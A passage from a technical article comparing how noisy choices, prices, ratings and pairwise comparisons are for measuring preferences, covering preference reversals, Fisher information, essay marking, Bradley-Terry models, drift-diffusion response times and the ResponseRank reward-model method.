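| Method | Average noise | Median noise | Right order, £1 apart | Right order, £3 apart |
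|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | £3.59 | £1.70 | 72% | 96% |
| Incentivised pricing | £3.78 | £3.36 | 59% | 76% |
| Willingness to accept | £4.04 | £3.74 | 61% | 78% |
| Willingness to pay | £4.41 | £4.88 | 58% | 72% |

The median person's choices were about half as noisy as their prices. The average error was only slightly lower for choices than for prices, because three people had choice errors of more than £10. Hey and colleagues left out a fourth person, whose choices looked completely random and would have raised the average further.

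These people may not have been careless. One had a choice error of £18 but named prices that fitted the model to within a pound. Perhaps this person used different rules for choosing and pricing, and the difference showed up as noise in the model.

Choosing between two lotteries was the method most likely to order them correctly for 14 of the 22 people. This is partly because ordering them by price involves two errors, one for each price, while a choice involves only one. But a choice was typically less noisy than even a single price, which the crowd experiments could not establish. The evidence is limited by the small sample. The difference in noise was significant at the 5% level for willingness to pay, but only at the 10% level for the other two pricing methods.

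Willingness to pay also had the largest bias. After the correction, people who bid nothing for a lottery appear to have valued it at about £8 on average, and those who bid £40 at about £44. No prize was above £40, so the second figure is impossible and the correction can only be rough. A person who bids £5 too little for everything still ranks the lotteries correctly, but a town that used such bids to decide how much to spend on a playground would spend too little.

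Hey and colleagues found no significant bias in choices, so they assumed there was none. The journal version, *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences* (2009), repeats the analysis with a second theory of how people value risk. It again finds that choices are generally the least noisy, and advises using answers only in the kind of situation where people gave them.

### Ratings predict choices better than prices do

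Prices might be noisy because it is hard to name any number, or because it is hard to name a sum of money in particular. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) compared liking ratings with prices in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*. People first valued snack foods one at a time on a scale from 0 to 4, then chose between pairs of the same foods. The researchers counted how often people chose the food they had valued more highly.

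Everyone saw the same scale, but participants were randomly assigned to use it in different ways. One group rated how much they would like to eat each food. Another did the same, knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two random foods. The last group stated how much they would pay in dollars, using the incentivised pricing method.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 181 | 206 |
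| Foods | 144 | 80 |
| Choices per person | 300 | 200 |
| Choices matching plain ratings | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Choices matching rewarded ratings | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Choices matching willingness to pay | 71.8% | 71.3% |

Plain ratings did best in both experiments, although the online difference was small and only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.048). They were also about half a second quicker per food than prices. Rewarding people for careful ratings brought no improvement.

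Hascher and colleagues suspect that prices did worse because people used less of the scale. In the laboratory, the average price was $1.09, and the variance of a person's prices was a third that of plain ratings. When two values are close together, a small error can reverse their order. To test this, the researchers left out all pairs with values no more than 0.5 apart. The gap between plain ratings and prices then fell from 6.6 points to 2.5 in the laboratory, but stayed at about 2.5 online.

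However, the remaining gap probably understates the disadvantage of prices. Half a point was a bigger step for people who squeezed their prices into a narrow range, so only their clearest preferences were left in the test. A narrow range may also be accurate, because people might value most snacks at about a dollar. In that case, prices contain information that ratings can't give, such as whether someone would rather have the snack or two dollars.

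We can't tell from this experiment whether choices are less noisy than ratings, because the ratings were judged by how well they matched the choices. If people picked the food they truly preferred just 85% of the time, even perfect ratings would match only 85% of their choices. The 78.4% match rate therefore reflects noise in both the ratings and the choices. All three groups did the same choice task, so the comparison between ratings and prices is still fair.

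### When choices and prices disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, a pattern called preference reversal. Suppose one lottery offers an 80% chance of £10 and another a 20% chance of £40. Someone might choose the safer one, then price it at £7 and the riskier one at £9.

Noise can produce many reversals by itself. Suppose a person values the safer lottery £1 more, and has the median chances from Hey and colleagues' experiment of ordering the two correctly, 72% by choosing and 59% by incentivised pricing. If the errors are independent, the results are:

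| | Safer lottery priced higher | Riskier lottery priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery chosen | 42% | 30% |
| Riskier lottery chosen | 17% | 11% |

This person's choice and prices would contradict each other 46% of the time (the numbers in the table are rounded). The usual kind of reversal, in which someone chooses the safer lottery but prices the riskier one higher, would be almost twice as common as the opposite kind. So a lopsided pattern doesn't prove that anything besides noise is causing the reversals. Hey and colleagues cite a study by Schmidt and Hey, which found that reversals often come from errors in pricing and seldom from errors in choosing.

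But noise can't explain why the usual kind of reversal is more common whichever lottery people prefer. If the person in the example valued the riskier lottery £1 more, the 30% and the 17% would swap. If carelessness causes reversals, better incentives should also reduce them, but reversals became more common when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested this in 1979.

The other explanation is that people construct a preference when someone asks, rather than reporting one they already have. The question then affects what they construct. Naming a price in pounds might draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing might draw attention to the chance of winning it. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of an expectant father looking at baby strollers for the first time. He notices that some are heavier than others, but he has no existing view on which weight is better. He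 could decide that heavy ones are better because they are stable, or that light ones are better because they are easy to steer.

Experiments can distinguish the two explanations, because random error that is equally likely in both directions can shrink a group's majority but can't reverse it. If 70% of residents prefer the playground to the mural, and each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, then 58% of answers will favour the playground. More noise would bring this closer to 50%.

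*The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* reports reversals of this stronger kind. People judged apartments that differed in rent and in distance from campus, either by choosing between them or by rating how attractive they were. The order of the same two apartments differed between choices and ratings. It also changed when the other apartments in the study had a wider range of rents and a narrower range of distances, even if the task stayed the same. Unless the reversals are due to chance, either at least one format is biased or there is no single preference to measure.

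The right response to contradictory answers depends on what causes them. If the cause is noise, asking more often and averaging will help. But if people construct their preferences, more answers will only give a more precise estimate of how they answer that particular question. It then makes sense to ask in the form that most resembles the real decision, which is close to the advice in the journal version of Hey and colleagues' paper.

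### Choices compared with ratings

*Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023), a paper in the journal *Decision*, directly compares choosing with rating. In simulations and experiments, a larger share of people preferred the better option when they chose than when they rated. The paper attributes this to choices being more sensitive to differences in utility and ratings sometimes being noisier. The size of the effect depends on how many steps the rating scale has, what kind of judgment people make on it, how far apart the options are and whether people see them together.

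Sensitivity and noise are easy to confuse. A resident who slightly prefers the playground to the mural might give both the middle score on a five-step scale, every day for a month. A reliability test would show no noise, but the town still wouldn't learn which project the resident prefers.

In *Do Discrete Choice Experiments and Rating Scales Elicit the Same Preference Judgments?*, Gronau, Bennett and colleagues (2023) compared a model in which people use the same internal value to choose and rate an option with a model in which each task has its own value. Their results favoured the shared-value model and suggested that choices measure the value more sensitively than ratings do. This is some evidence against the idea that people construct a new preference for each format, although they may still weigh rent and distance differently in other settings.

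Best-worst choices also seem to work well for matters of taste. Burton and colleagues had 389 people judge the attractiveness of 30 faces, both by scoring them from 1 to 9 and by picking the best and worst from sets of five. They then ranked the faces within six sets of three. Best-worst choices predicted the rankings better than scores did in all six sets. But ranking three faces is much more like making a best-worst choice than giving a score, and the best-worst task again showed people each face more often.

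The advantage of comparisons therefore seems to carry over from factual questions to preferences, at least when the goal is to find out which option someone prefers. The evidence is strongest when comparisons are tested against prices, where the median person's choice had about half the noise of a single price. It is weaker when they are tested against ratings. Two of the studies suggest that choices are more sensitive, but the crowd workers who judged taglines did no better with comparisons, and the test with faces involved five times as many looks for best-worst choices as for ratings. Ratings also predicted choices better than prices did, so we can't assume that a rating is as noisy as a price.

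## How much less noisy must comparisons be to give the better estimate?

Comparisons leave out the size of the gap between two options, so they must be less noisy or faster than scores to give a better estimate. Shah and colleagues tried to work out how large this advantage must be from each format's minimax risk. Any method of turning answers into estimates has a worst-case error, which is its largest average squared error across all possible true utilities. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, so it is the best accuracy that can be guaranteed whatever the true utilities are.

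Their Theorem 1 covers n answers about d options. In the score version, people score each option n/d times. In the comparison version, they compare every pair equally often. The random error has a standard deviation of σ_c in a score and σ in a comparison, and B is the furthest that any option's utility can lie from the average. If n is large enough, the minimax risk per option is:

- Scores: σ_c² × d/n
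- Comparisons: at least 0.0008κ × σ² × d/n, and at most (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)). This is the chance of picking the better of two options that are as far apart as B allows, multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one.

The first line is the ordinary formula for the squared error of an average. If a town collects 100 scores for ten projects, and each score has a random error of 10 points, the squared error is 100 × 10/100 = 10, so a typical estimate is about 3 points off.

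Both lines contain d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves the error in either format. Unless one format is biased, the better format depends only on σ, σ_c and B, not on the number of answers. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of scores and graded comparisons of 100 items. When an answer used the same amount of the budget in either format, their accuracy stayed close as the budget grew from 10 answers to 100,000, though graded comparisons were slightly more accurate.

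The theorem's bounds are too far apart to locate the break-even point. If B and σ are both 1, κ is about 0.022, and the multiplier on the comparison side could be anywhere between 0.00002 and 10,000. The theorem then guarantees a better estimate from comparisons only if scores are more than 100 times as noisy, and from scores only if comparisons are more than about 240 times as noisy. In simulations with these values of B and σ, Shah and colleagues found multipliers between 0 and 9. They left the exact boundary for future work.

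They advise trying both formats on a few questions with known answers, estimating the noise in each, and then choosing one. That choice requires a more precise rule than the theorem provides.

### What one comparison is worth

Fisher information gives such a rule. It measures how precisely an answer determines an unknown number. With many answers, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by their total information.

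Suppose the gap a resident feels between two projects is the true gap plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the resident could report the felt gap exactly, the answer would carry 1/σ² of information. In a comparison, the resident reports only which project is ahead. For an answer with two possible values,

information = (change in P per unit of gap)² / (P × (1 − P))

where P is the chance of picking the first project. When the projects are tied, P is ½ and changes by 0.399/σ per unit of gap. The information is therefore (0.399/σ)² / 0.25, or 0.64/σ², which is 64% of what the exact report would carry.

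The precise fraction is 2/π. Engineers know it from receivers that record only whether a signal is positive or negative, and *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) gives the formula for signals of any strength. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that better yes-or-no questions can't improve on this fraction. When each normally distributed reading is reduced to one bit, the squared error is eventually at least π/2 times as large as it is with the full readings, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

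To estimate the same gap from scores, the town needs one score for each project. The difference between them has a variance of 2σ_c², so it carries 1/(2σ_c²) of information. For near ties, one comparison beats two scores if

2/(πσ²) > 1/(2σ_c²), or σ² < (4/π) × σ_c² ≈ 1.27 × σ_c²

So a comparison between similar options doesn't have to be less noisy than a score at all. Its standard deviation can be up to 13% higher. But the limit gets stricter as the gap grows:

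| True gap, in units of σ | How often people pick the better option | Information kept | One comparison beats two scores if σ²/σ_c² is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The crowd experiments show at most that a comparison has less than √2 times the noise of a score. The variance ratio could therefore be just under 2, so the experiments don't establish that comparisons meet even the easiest of these limits.

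If the town collects equal numbers of answers about two projects, each comparison competes with one score instead of two, so the limit for near ties doubles to 2.55. In a longer list, each score helps to place a project against all the others, which makes scores better value. When people compare every pair equally often and the d options are nearly tied, n answers estimate the gap between any two options with these variances:

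- Scores: 2dσ_c²/n
- Comparisons: π(d − 1)σ²/(2n)

Comparisons therefore win if σ²/σ_c² is below 1.27 × d/(d − 1). That is 1.41 for ten options and 1.29 for a hundred.

The same calculation narrows down the multiplier in Theorem 1. For a long list and many answers, the multiplier is about 0.8 when all the options are nearly tied, and about 1.3 when B and σ are both 1 and half the options are at the top of the allowed range and half at the bottom.

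### Estimating the size or only the order

Making comparisons less noisy can make them worse at measuring preference strength, because when everyone picks the same option, we can't tell a moderate gap from a huge one. A comparison gives the most information about the size of a gap when σ is about 0.64 times the gap, so that people pick the better option 94% of the time. If σ_c is less than about 0.9 times the gap, two scores measure it better than one comparison, whatever σ is.

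In the lottery experiment by Hey and colleagues, the median noise was £1.70 for choices and £3.36 for incentivised prices, which gives a variance ratio of 0.26. For a person whose noise matched both medians, one choice would give more information than two prices about the difference in value between two lotteries if that difference was less than about £3.40. For larger differences, the two prices would give more.

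The choice is still better at showing which lottery the person prefers, however large the gap. One comparison is more likely than two scores to give the right order whenever its noise variance is less than twice that of a score. If the town pools many answers, by taking a majority vote of comparisons or averaging scores, the long-run limit is 1.27 times a score's noise variance for near ties and falls only to equal variance for very large gaps. A town that only wants a ranking can accept noisier comparisons than one that wants to know how much more people value the roof.

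### Scores with few steps

These limits assume exact scores, but people have to round. If the steps on the scale are as wide as the standard deviation of the random error, rounding adds about 8% to the variance, and steps half as wide add about 2%. This agrees with *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013), which shows that the loss of information shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

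Very wide steps on the rating scale do more harm. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that a fine ranking takes more ratings than comparisons if the ratings have only a few levels, even when nobody makes random errors. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the extreme case and loses at least 36% of the information, as a comparison does. One comparison of two nearly tied items therefore gives a better estimate than two such ratings if its noise variance is less than twice that of a single rating.

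### Information per minute

We can account for speed by dividing the information in an answer by the time it takes. Suppose a score takes eight seconds and has a random error of 10 points, while a comparison takes five seconds and has an error of 12 points. The variance ratio is 1.44, so one comparison is worth less than two scores, even when the two options are tied. But the town could collect three comparisons in the 16 seconds that two scores take.

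The table shows how long it would take to estimate the gap between two projects with a standard error of 3 points, if all residents value the projects equally:

| True gap | Comparisons: information per minute | Comparisons: time needed | Scores: information per minute | Scores: time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.053 | 2 minutes | 0.019 | 6 minutes |
| 12 points | 0.037 | 3 minutes | 0.019 | 6 minutes |
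| 24 points | 0.011 | 10 minutes | 0.019 | 6 minutes |

For a longer list of nearly tied options, comparisons give more information per minute if

(σ²/σ_c²) × (time per comparison / time per score) < 1.27 × d/(d − 1)

With ten projects, the left side is 1.44 × 5/8 = 0.90 and the right side is 1.41, so comparisons still give the better estimate, though by a smaller margin than with two projects.

The same reasoning applies to asking labelers for the size of the gap. When two options are tied, stating the exact gap gives 1.57 times as much information as choosing between them. If this takes up to 10% longer, as it did for Whitfill and Slocum's labelers, the extra time is worthwhile unless stating an amount also raises the noise variance by more than about 43%. Whitfill and Slocum's models had 56% lower squared error when trained on the amounts than when trained on plain choices, but this supports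 the calculation only indirectly, because it measures the error in the models' predictions.

Comparisons can also cost more than scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) simulated using people's judgments to find the best few items on a fixed budget. The simulated people's comparisons were right 85% of the time, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were right 75% of the time. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, using comparisons alone worked about as well as mixing the two. When it cost three times as much, the loss from picking the wrong items rose by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mix.

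### Marking essays

Exam essays are a hard case for comparisons because reading takes up so much of the time. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), experienced examiners judged English essays by 16-year-olds. A comparison took 3.65 minutes on average, and a simple score, the sum of two quick grades, took 3.13 minutes. With 150 essays in each format, the rule above requires a comparison between near ties to have less than about 1.1 times the noise variance of a score to give the better estimate.

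To see how good the results were, Walland and Benton correlated them with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam. These combinations gave similar correlations:

| Simple scores per essay | Hours | Correlation | Comparisons each essay appeared in | Hours | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | 4 | 18 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.68 | 8 | 37 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.71 | 10 | 46 | 0.71 |
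| 4 | 31 | 0.73 | 14 | 64 | 0.73 |

Comparisons took about twice as long to reach the same correlation. In the third row, 750 comparisons did as well as 450 scores. If the essays in each pair had been nearly tied, this would mean that a comparison had about 2.1 times the noise variance of a score. The true ratio is probably lower, because the software paired essays at random and many pairs must have been far apart. The factor of two in time is also uncertain, because each format used different essays and the differences in correlation between formats were not statistically significant.

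An earlier study of 150 essays, Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suggests why comparisons did no better. One group of examiners compared pairs of essays, and another group of 17 gave ordinary marks. For each pair the first group had compared, Benton and Gallacher took one marker's marks for both essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as the real ones. Seeing two essays together therefore didn't seem to reduce the noise. This suggests that a comparison had about twice the noise variance of a mark, leaving out the marker's leniency, which cancels when the same person judges both essays.

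A comparison in this study took 3.5 minutes, and the researchers estimated from a questionnaire that marking an essay took about seven. Multiplying the variance ratio of 2 by the time ratio of ½ gives 1, which is below the limit of 1.28, so the rule for near ties predicts that comparisons will do slightly better. But the comparisons took as long in total as marking every essay three times, and they predicted other results only as well as marking every essay twice. Random pairing may again be why they did worse, since it produces many pairs in which the better essay is obvious.

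### Five workers per format

Shah and colleagues also used three of their crowd tasks to test how well each format worked when workers' answers were pooled. They drew five workers at random from each version, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. This time they didn't convert the scores into comparisons. They fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons, then rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1.

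| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better rank correlation in all three tasks. For piano notes, they put about 24% of pairs in the wrong order, against 35% for scores. Scores had slightly lower squared error for misspellings, but the 2015 preprint gives margins of error of 0.035 and 0.045 for those two figures, so the methods are effectively tied there. Even these margins may be too small, because all 100 rounds drew on the same small pool of workers.

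These squared errors are large. If the true values were evenly spaced, placing every item in the middle of the scale would give an error of about 0.4, and only the comparisons of distances did much better than that. The rescaling may also have increased the error for scores, because one extremely high estimate pushes all the others together at the bottom of the scale.

Shah and colleagues point out that the two formats had the most similar raw error rates in the misspellings task, where scores did best. This fits their theory, but the revised error rates weaken the argument. In the revised rates, the gap between the formats is almost the same for misspellings as for distances, yet the pooled results for the two tasks are very different.

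The test used the same number of workers for each format, not the same amount of time. According to the revised median times, workers took 49–60% as long to make comparisons as to give scores. Eight to ten people could therefore have made comparisons in the total time five people needed to give scores. With that many workers, comparisons would probably have given the better estimate for misspellings too.

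## Can preference strength be inferred without asking for it?

A town that has only asked people to choose between projects can still look for signs of preference strength in how often they pick one project over another, or how long they take to decide. This requires no extra questions, but the town has to make assumptions about what causes inconsistent answers and delays.

### From frequency to strength

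If a resident picks the roof over the playground in 90% of repeated comparisons, the gap between them in the Bradley-Terry model is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 units. At 99%, the gap is 4.6 units. These figures depend on the assumed error distribution, especially near 100%. The gap at 99.9% is 3.1 times the gap at 90% in the Bradley-Terry model, but 2.4 times in Thurstone's model.

Both models, in their standard form, also assume that errors are equally large for every pair. That is unlikely when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose the town asks about two designs for the playground, one with slightly better swings, and the gap between them is half the spread of the error in one option. With independent errors, Thurstone's model predicts that a resident picks the better design 64% of the time. But a bad mood would affect the resident's judgment of both designs alike. If the errors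 have a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to 87% because the designs are easier to tell apart, even though the preference is no stronger.

Duffy and Smith changed the stakes without changing how hard the options were to tell apart. They paid people according to the length of the line they picked. An extra 20 pixels earned $1 at the low rate and $2 at the high rate, and everyone judged the same 60 pairs at both rates. People took longer at the high rate but did not pick the longer line more often, so the doubling of the stakes could not be inferred from their choice frequencies.

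Some theorists define preference strength as the strength of the evidence that one option is better. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) measures this evidence by how far a few seconds of thought shift someone's odds of choosing A over B, and states as a key assumption that it is also the strength of the preference. But a resident could be certain that one set of swings is better and still hardly care which one the town buys.

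Without any assumption about errors, choice frequencies don't even show which option a person prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves this, noting that specialists already knew it. Suppose a resident prefers the mural by one unit on dry days and the roof by five units on wet days, and 60% of days are dry. The resident picks the mural 60% of the time but prefers the roof by 1.4 units on average.

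Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies with their mood, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time, although the gamble has about 5% more utility on average. The gamble's advantage depends on giving the sure payment a utility of 1 in every mood. If we fix the utility of winning 20 instead, the sure payment has almost twice the average utility of the gamble. Averaging over one person's moods therefore requires a common unit, just as averaging over different people does.

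### One answer per pair

Most surveys ask each person about a pair only once. The observed frequency is then 0% or 100%, and the best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry model is infinite. Linking the pairs through shared options doesn't solve this when there are few answers. If a resident compares each pair of options from the roof, the playground and the mural once, consistent answers lead to infinite gaps and circular answers lead to gaps of zero. Even ten repeats per pair may not be enough, because someone who chooses one option 90% of the time has a 35% chance of choosing it all ten times.

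Companies that train AI systems on human choices usually have this kind of data, yet their reward models produce finite gaps. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains that these models tend to give similar options similar values, so an answer about one pair also affects the estimates for others. The resulting gaps contain some information about strength, but they depend partly on the model's design.

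Researchers can also pool many people's answers, but then differences in taste look like noise. Suppose 60% of residents prefer the mural to the playground by 3 units, and the other 40% prefer the playground by 6. In the Bradley-Terry model, about 57% of all answers favour the mural. Fitting the model to the pooled answers would give a gap of 0.3 units in favour of the mural, although the average gap is 0.6 units in favour of the playground.

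### Paintings and faces

*Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022) tested whether pooled choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. The 144 people analysed had compared each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 abstract paintings once. They had also rated every painting from −10 to 10 before and after the comparisons. The choices fitted the model well (p = 0.63, where a low value would indicate a poor fit).

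Kattner and Gast use a version of the model in which each painting has a weight w:

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

The most popular painting had 16.6 times the weight of the least popular one, which was interpreted as meaning that people liked it more than 16 times as much. But the weight is e^u, where u is the utility in the usual formula, so the same result can be written as a utility gap of 2.8 units. Either way, the prediction is that about 94% of people would pick the more popular painting, and 137 of the 144 did. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether liking corresponds to the weight or to its logarithm.

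The study's average ratings were almost a linear function of the logarithm of the weight, which explained 89% of the variation in the first ratings and 97% in the second. Kattner and Gast conclude that the differences between ratings can't be taken at face value. But the logarithm of the weight is the utility in the Bradley-Terry formula, so equal steps in the average ratings match equal gaps in utility. If we measure preference strength by those gaps, the study supports treating average ratings as an interval scale.

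The model fitted poorly when 196 people compared 20 photographs of faces (p = 0.003). A more flexible model that took the gender of the face into account had an acceptable fit. The original model also fitted well when the researchers analysed women's and men's answers separately (p = 0.70 for each). A poor fit is harder to detect in smaller groups, but women and men did rank the faces slightly differently, so combining their answers may have caused the poor fit.

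The painting data can show how much of the apparent noise came from differences between people. Twenty paintings form 1,140 sets of three. If each person had judged every pair independently, with probabilities equal to the pooled frequencies, we would expect about 210 circular sets per person. Kattner and Gast found an average of 39, so individuals were much more consistent than the pooled choices suggest. The gaps on the scale mainly reflect how many people preferred each painting, so a painting that almost everyone slightly prefers will look strongly preferred.

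### Why close calls take longer

The standard account of decision times is the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to a 1978 theory of memory by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff. Applied to a choice between the roof and the playground, it works like this:

1. A running total of evidence starts at zero, halfway between a boundary for the roof and a boundary for the playground.
2. At each moment, the total drifts towards the better option, at a speed proportional to the gap in utility. Random noise also pushes it in either direction.
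3. The person picks the option whose boundary the total reaches first.
4. The response time is the time needed to reach the boundary, plus time for things like reading and moving the hand.

With a for the distance to each boundary, v for the speed of the drift and s for the size of the noise:

- P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))
- Average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. In the second, tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. As the drift approaches zero, the average time approaches its maximum of a²/s². This table assumes that a tie takes four seconds on average, without reading or hand movements:

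| Gap | How often people pick the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 s |
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.9 s |
| 1.5 | 82% | 3.4 s |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 s |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.6 s |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.8 s |

Close choices take longer because the drift is weak and the noise keeps pushing the total back and forth. People therefore spend the most time on the decisions that matter least. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that discovering indifference takes longer than recognising a clear preference.

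Response times are better than choice frequencies for telling large gaps apart, but worse for small ones. In this model, telling a gap of 1.5 from a gap of 0.5 with 95% confidence takes about 27 choices for each pair using only frequencies, but about 165 using only average times. For gaps of 5 and 10, it takes more than 400 choices with frequencies but only about five with times. Response times therefore add most when preferences are so strong that people almost always give the same answer. Variation in reading time would make them less useful than this.

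Speed and consistency can also give conflicting estimates of preference strength. A cautious person waits for more evidence, which the model represents by moving the boundaries further out. If the boundaries are twice as far from the start and the gap between the roof and the playground stays the same, choosing takes 9.7 seconds instead of 3.4, and the person picks the roof 95% of the time instead of 82%. The slower choice suggests a weaker preference than a less cautious person's, although the greater consistency suggests a stronger one.

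### Recovering a preference from noisy choices

Response times can make up for not knowing the shape of the error. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger gap at the moment of choice leads to a quicker answer. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) be the share of those choices that the person makes within t seconds, with F_B(t) defined in the same way for B. Their main theorem is that A has at least as much utility as B on average if, for every t,

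p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t)

In other words, the person must have chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline. Suppose a resident picks the mural in 60 of 100 comparisons. If the mural is also ahead among the answers given within one second, within two seconds and so on, then the resident prefers the mural on average.

The resident who cares about the roof only on wet days would not pass this test. Strong preferences on wet days produce quick choices, so the roof leads among the fastest answers even though the resident chooses the mural more often overall. The theorem therefore can't show which option the resident prefers, since the mural fails the condition because of those fast answers, and an option that wins less than half of the choices, like the roof, never meets it.

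Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the condition always holds for data from standard drift-diffusion models, and from any model that has symmetric errors and satisfies their assumption about speed. Researchers who accept one of these models can therefore use the test without missing any preferences that the model would reveal.

To compare the sizes of gaps, they also assume that errors are symmetric. Suppose a resident picks the roof over the playground 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the gap at that moment is below zero. By symmetry, the gap is more than twice its true size in another 20%, and these moments produce the fastest 20 of every 80 choices of the roof. The 25th percentile of the times for choosing the roof is therefore the response time when the gap is exactly twice its true size. If the resident picks the roof over the mural 90% of the time, the matching percentile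 is the 11th, because 10 is about 11% of 90. The pair with the shorter time at its own percentile has the larger gap, whereas comparing average times could give the wrong order.

These methods require many timed answers to the same pair, which few surveys collect. Other researchers have tried to use response times with only one answer per pair.

### The order of the gaps

*Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) represents preferences by two orders, one for the options and one for the gaps between them. Formally, the two orders are consistent if a single utility function can represent both, a definition that *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) also uses.

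Jansen and colleagues propose two procedures based on simple ranking questions. The first infers the order of the gaps in preference between options from how long a person takes to consider each question. In the second, the person also labels the strength of each preference, which gives an approximate order. They state conditions under which each procedure finds the person's true preferences, and show that the best decision is sometimes clear before the procedure is complete.

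For example, suppose the town can build the playground for certain or apply for a grant that gives it an even chance of the roof or the mural. Applying is better if the gap in utility between the roof and the playground is larger than the gap between the playground and the mural. The town doesn't need to know the size of either gap. With the utilities used earlier, the gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, so it should apply. But the average decision times for these two pairs in the table differ by only half a second. A single timing of each pair would give the right order only slightly more often than a coin toss.

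Kaufmann and colleagues object that methods like this assume the same relationship between response time and preference strength for all answers. This assumption is more plausible when one person makes all the choices in similar conditions than when a company combines answers from hundreds of people.

### Phone contracts

*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied response times in 30 students in China. Each student made 30 choices between real phone contracts, which differed in six features such as the monthly fee and the amount of data. An eye tracker recorded how long the student looked at each feature. The researchers fitted a model to some of each student's choices and used it to predict the rest.

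Their model combines the Bradley-Terry formula with an equation for time. In the most successful version, response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of

e^−(c₁ × gap + c₂)

where c₁ is how strongly the gap affects a person's speed and c₂ adjusts for how fast that person is in general. A similar equation links the time spent looking at a feature to how much the contracts differ in value on that feature.

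Using both kinds of timing raised prediction accuracy from about 71% to 82%. Response time alone helped significantly with only one of the three distributions that Jiang and colleagues tried, the exponential. The benefit therefore depended on the choice of distribution, and 30 students are too few to show that the exponential would work elsewhere.

The test also measured only how well the model predicted which contract a student would choose. Jiang and colleagues report that students answered faster when the estimated gap was larger, but they had used the response times to estimate those gaps. A better test would compare the estimated gaps with an independent measure of strength, such as the price difference at which a student would switch contracts.

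### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to avoid having to choose an equation for time. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains a reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. Only the order of the times matters, so an annotator who always takes twice as long as another has no extra influence. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first was faster, the training maximises

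e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

The first factor rewards the model for making g₁ larger than g₂, and the added 1s reward it for making both gaps positive, so it also learns which option the annotator picked. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

They first tried it on simulated annotators who worked at very different speeds. ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. This table shows how closely the estimated sizes of the gaps correlated with the true ones after training on 50 comparisons:

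| How the simulation produced times | Choices only | Times sorted within each annotator | Times sorted across annotators | Shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Directly from the gap, with noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Sorting response times helped only when it was done separately for each annotator. Sorting them across annotators gave worse results than ignoring time, because slow annotators' answers were treated as weak preferences. The simulations assumed that larger gaps lead to faster answers, so the results show what the method can do if that assumption is true.

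The method did poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on real response times from 227 crowd workers comparing chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. Although they sorted the times separately for each worker and for texts of similar length, the times did not usefully indicate preference strength. They suspect this is because the workers also had to give reasons and answer other questions about each pair, which added to the recorded times.

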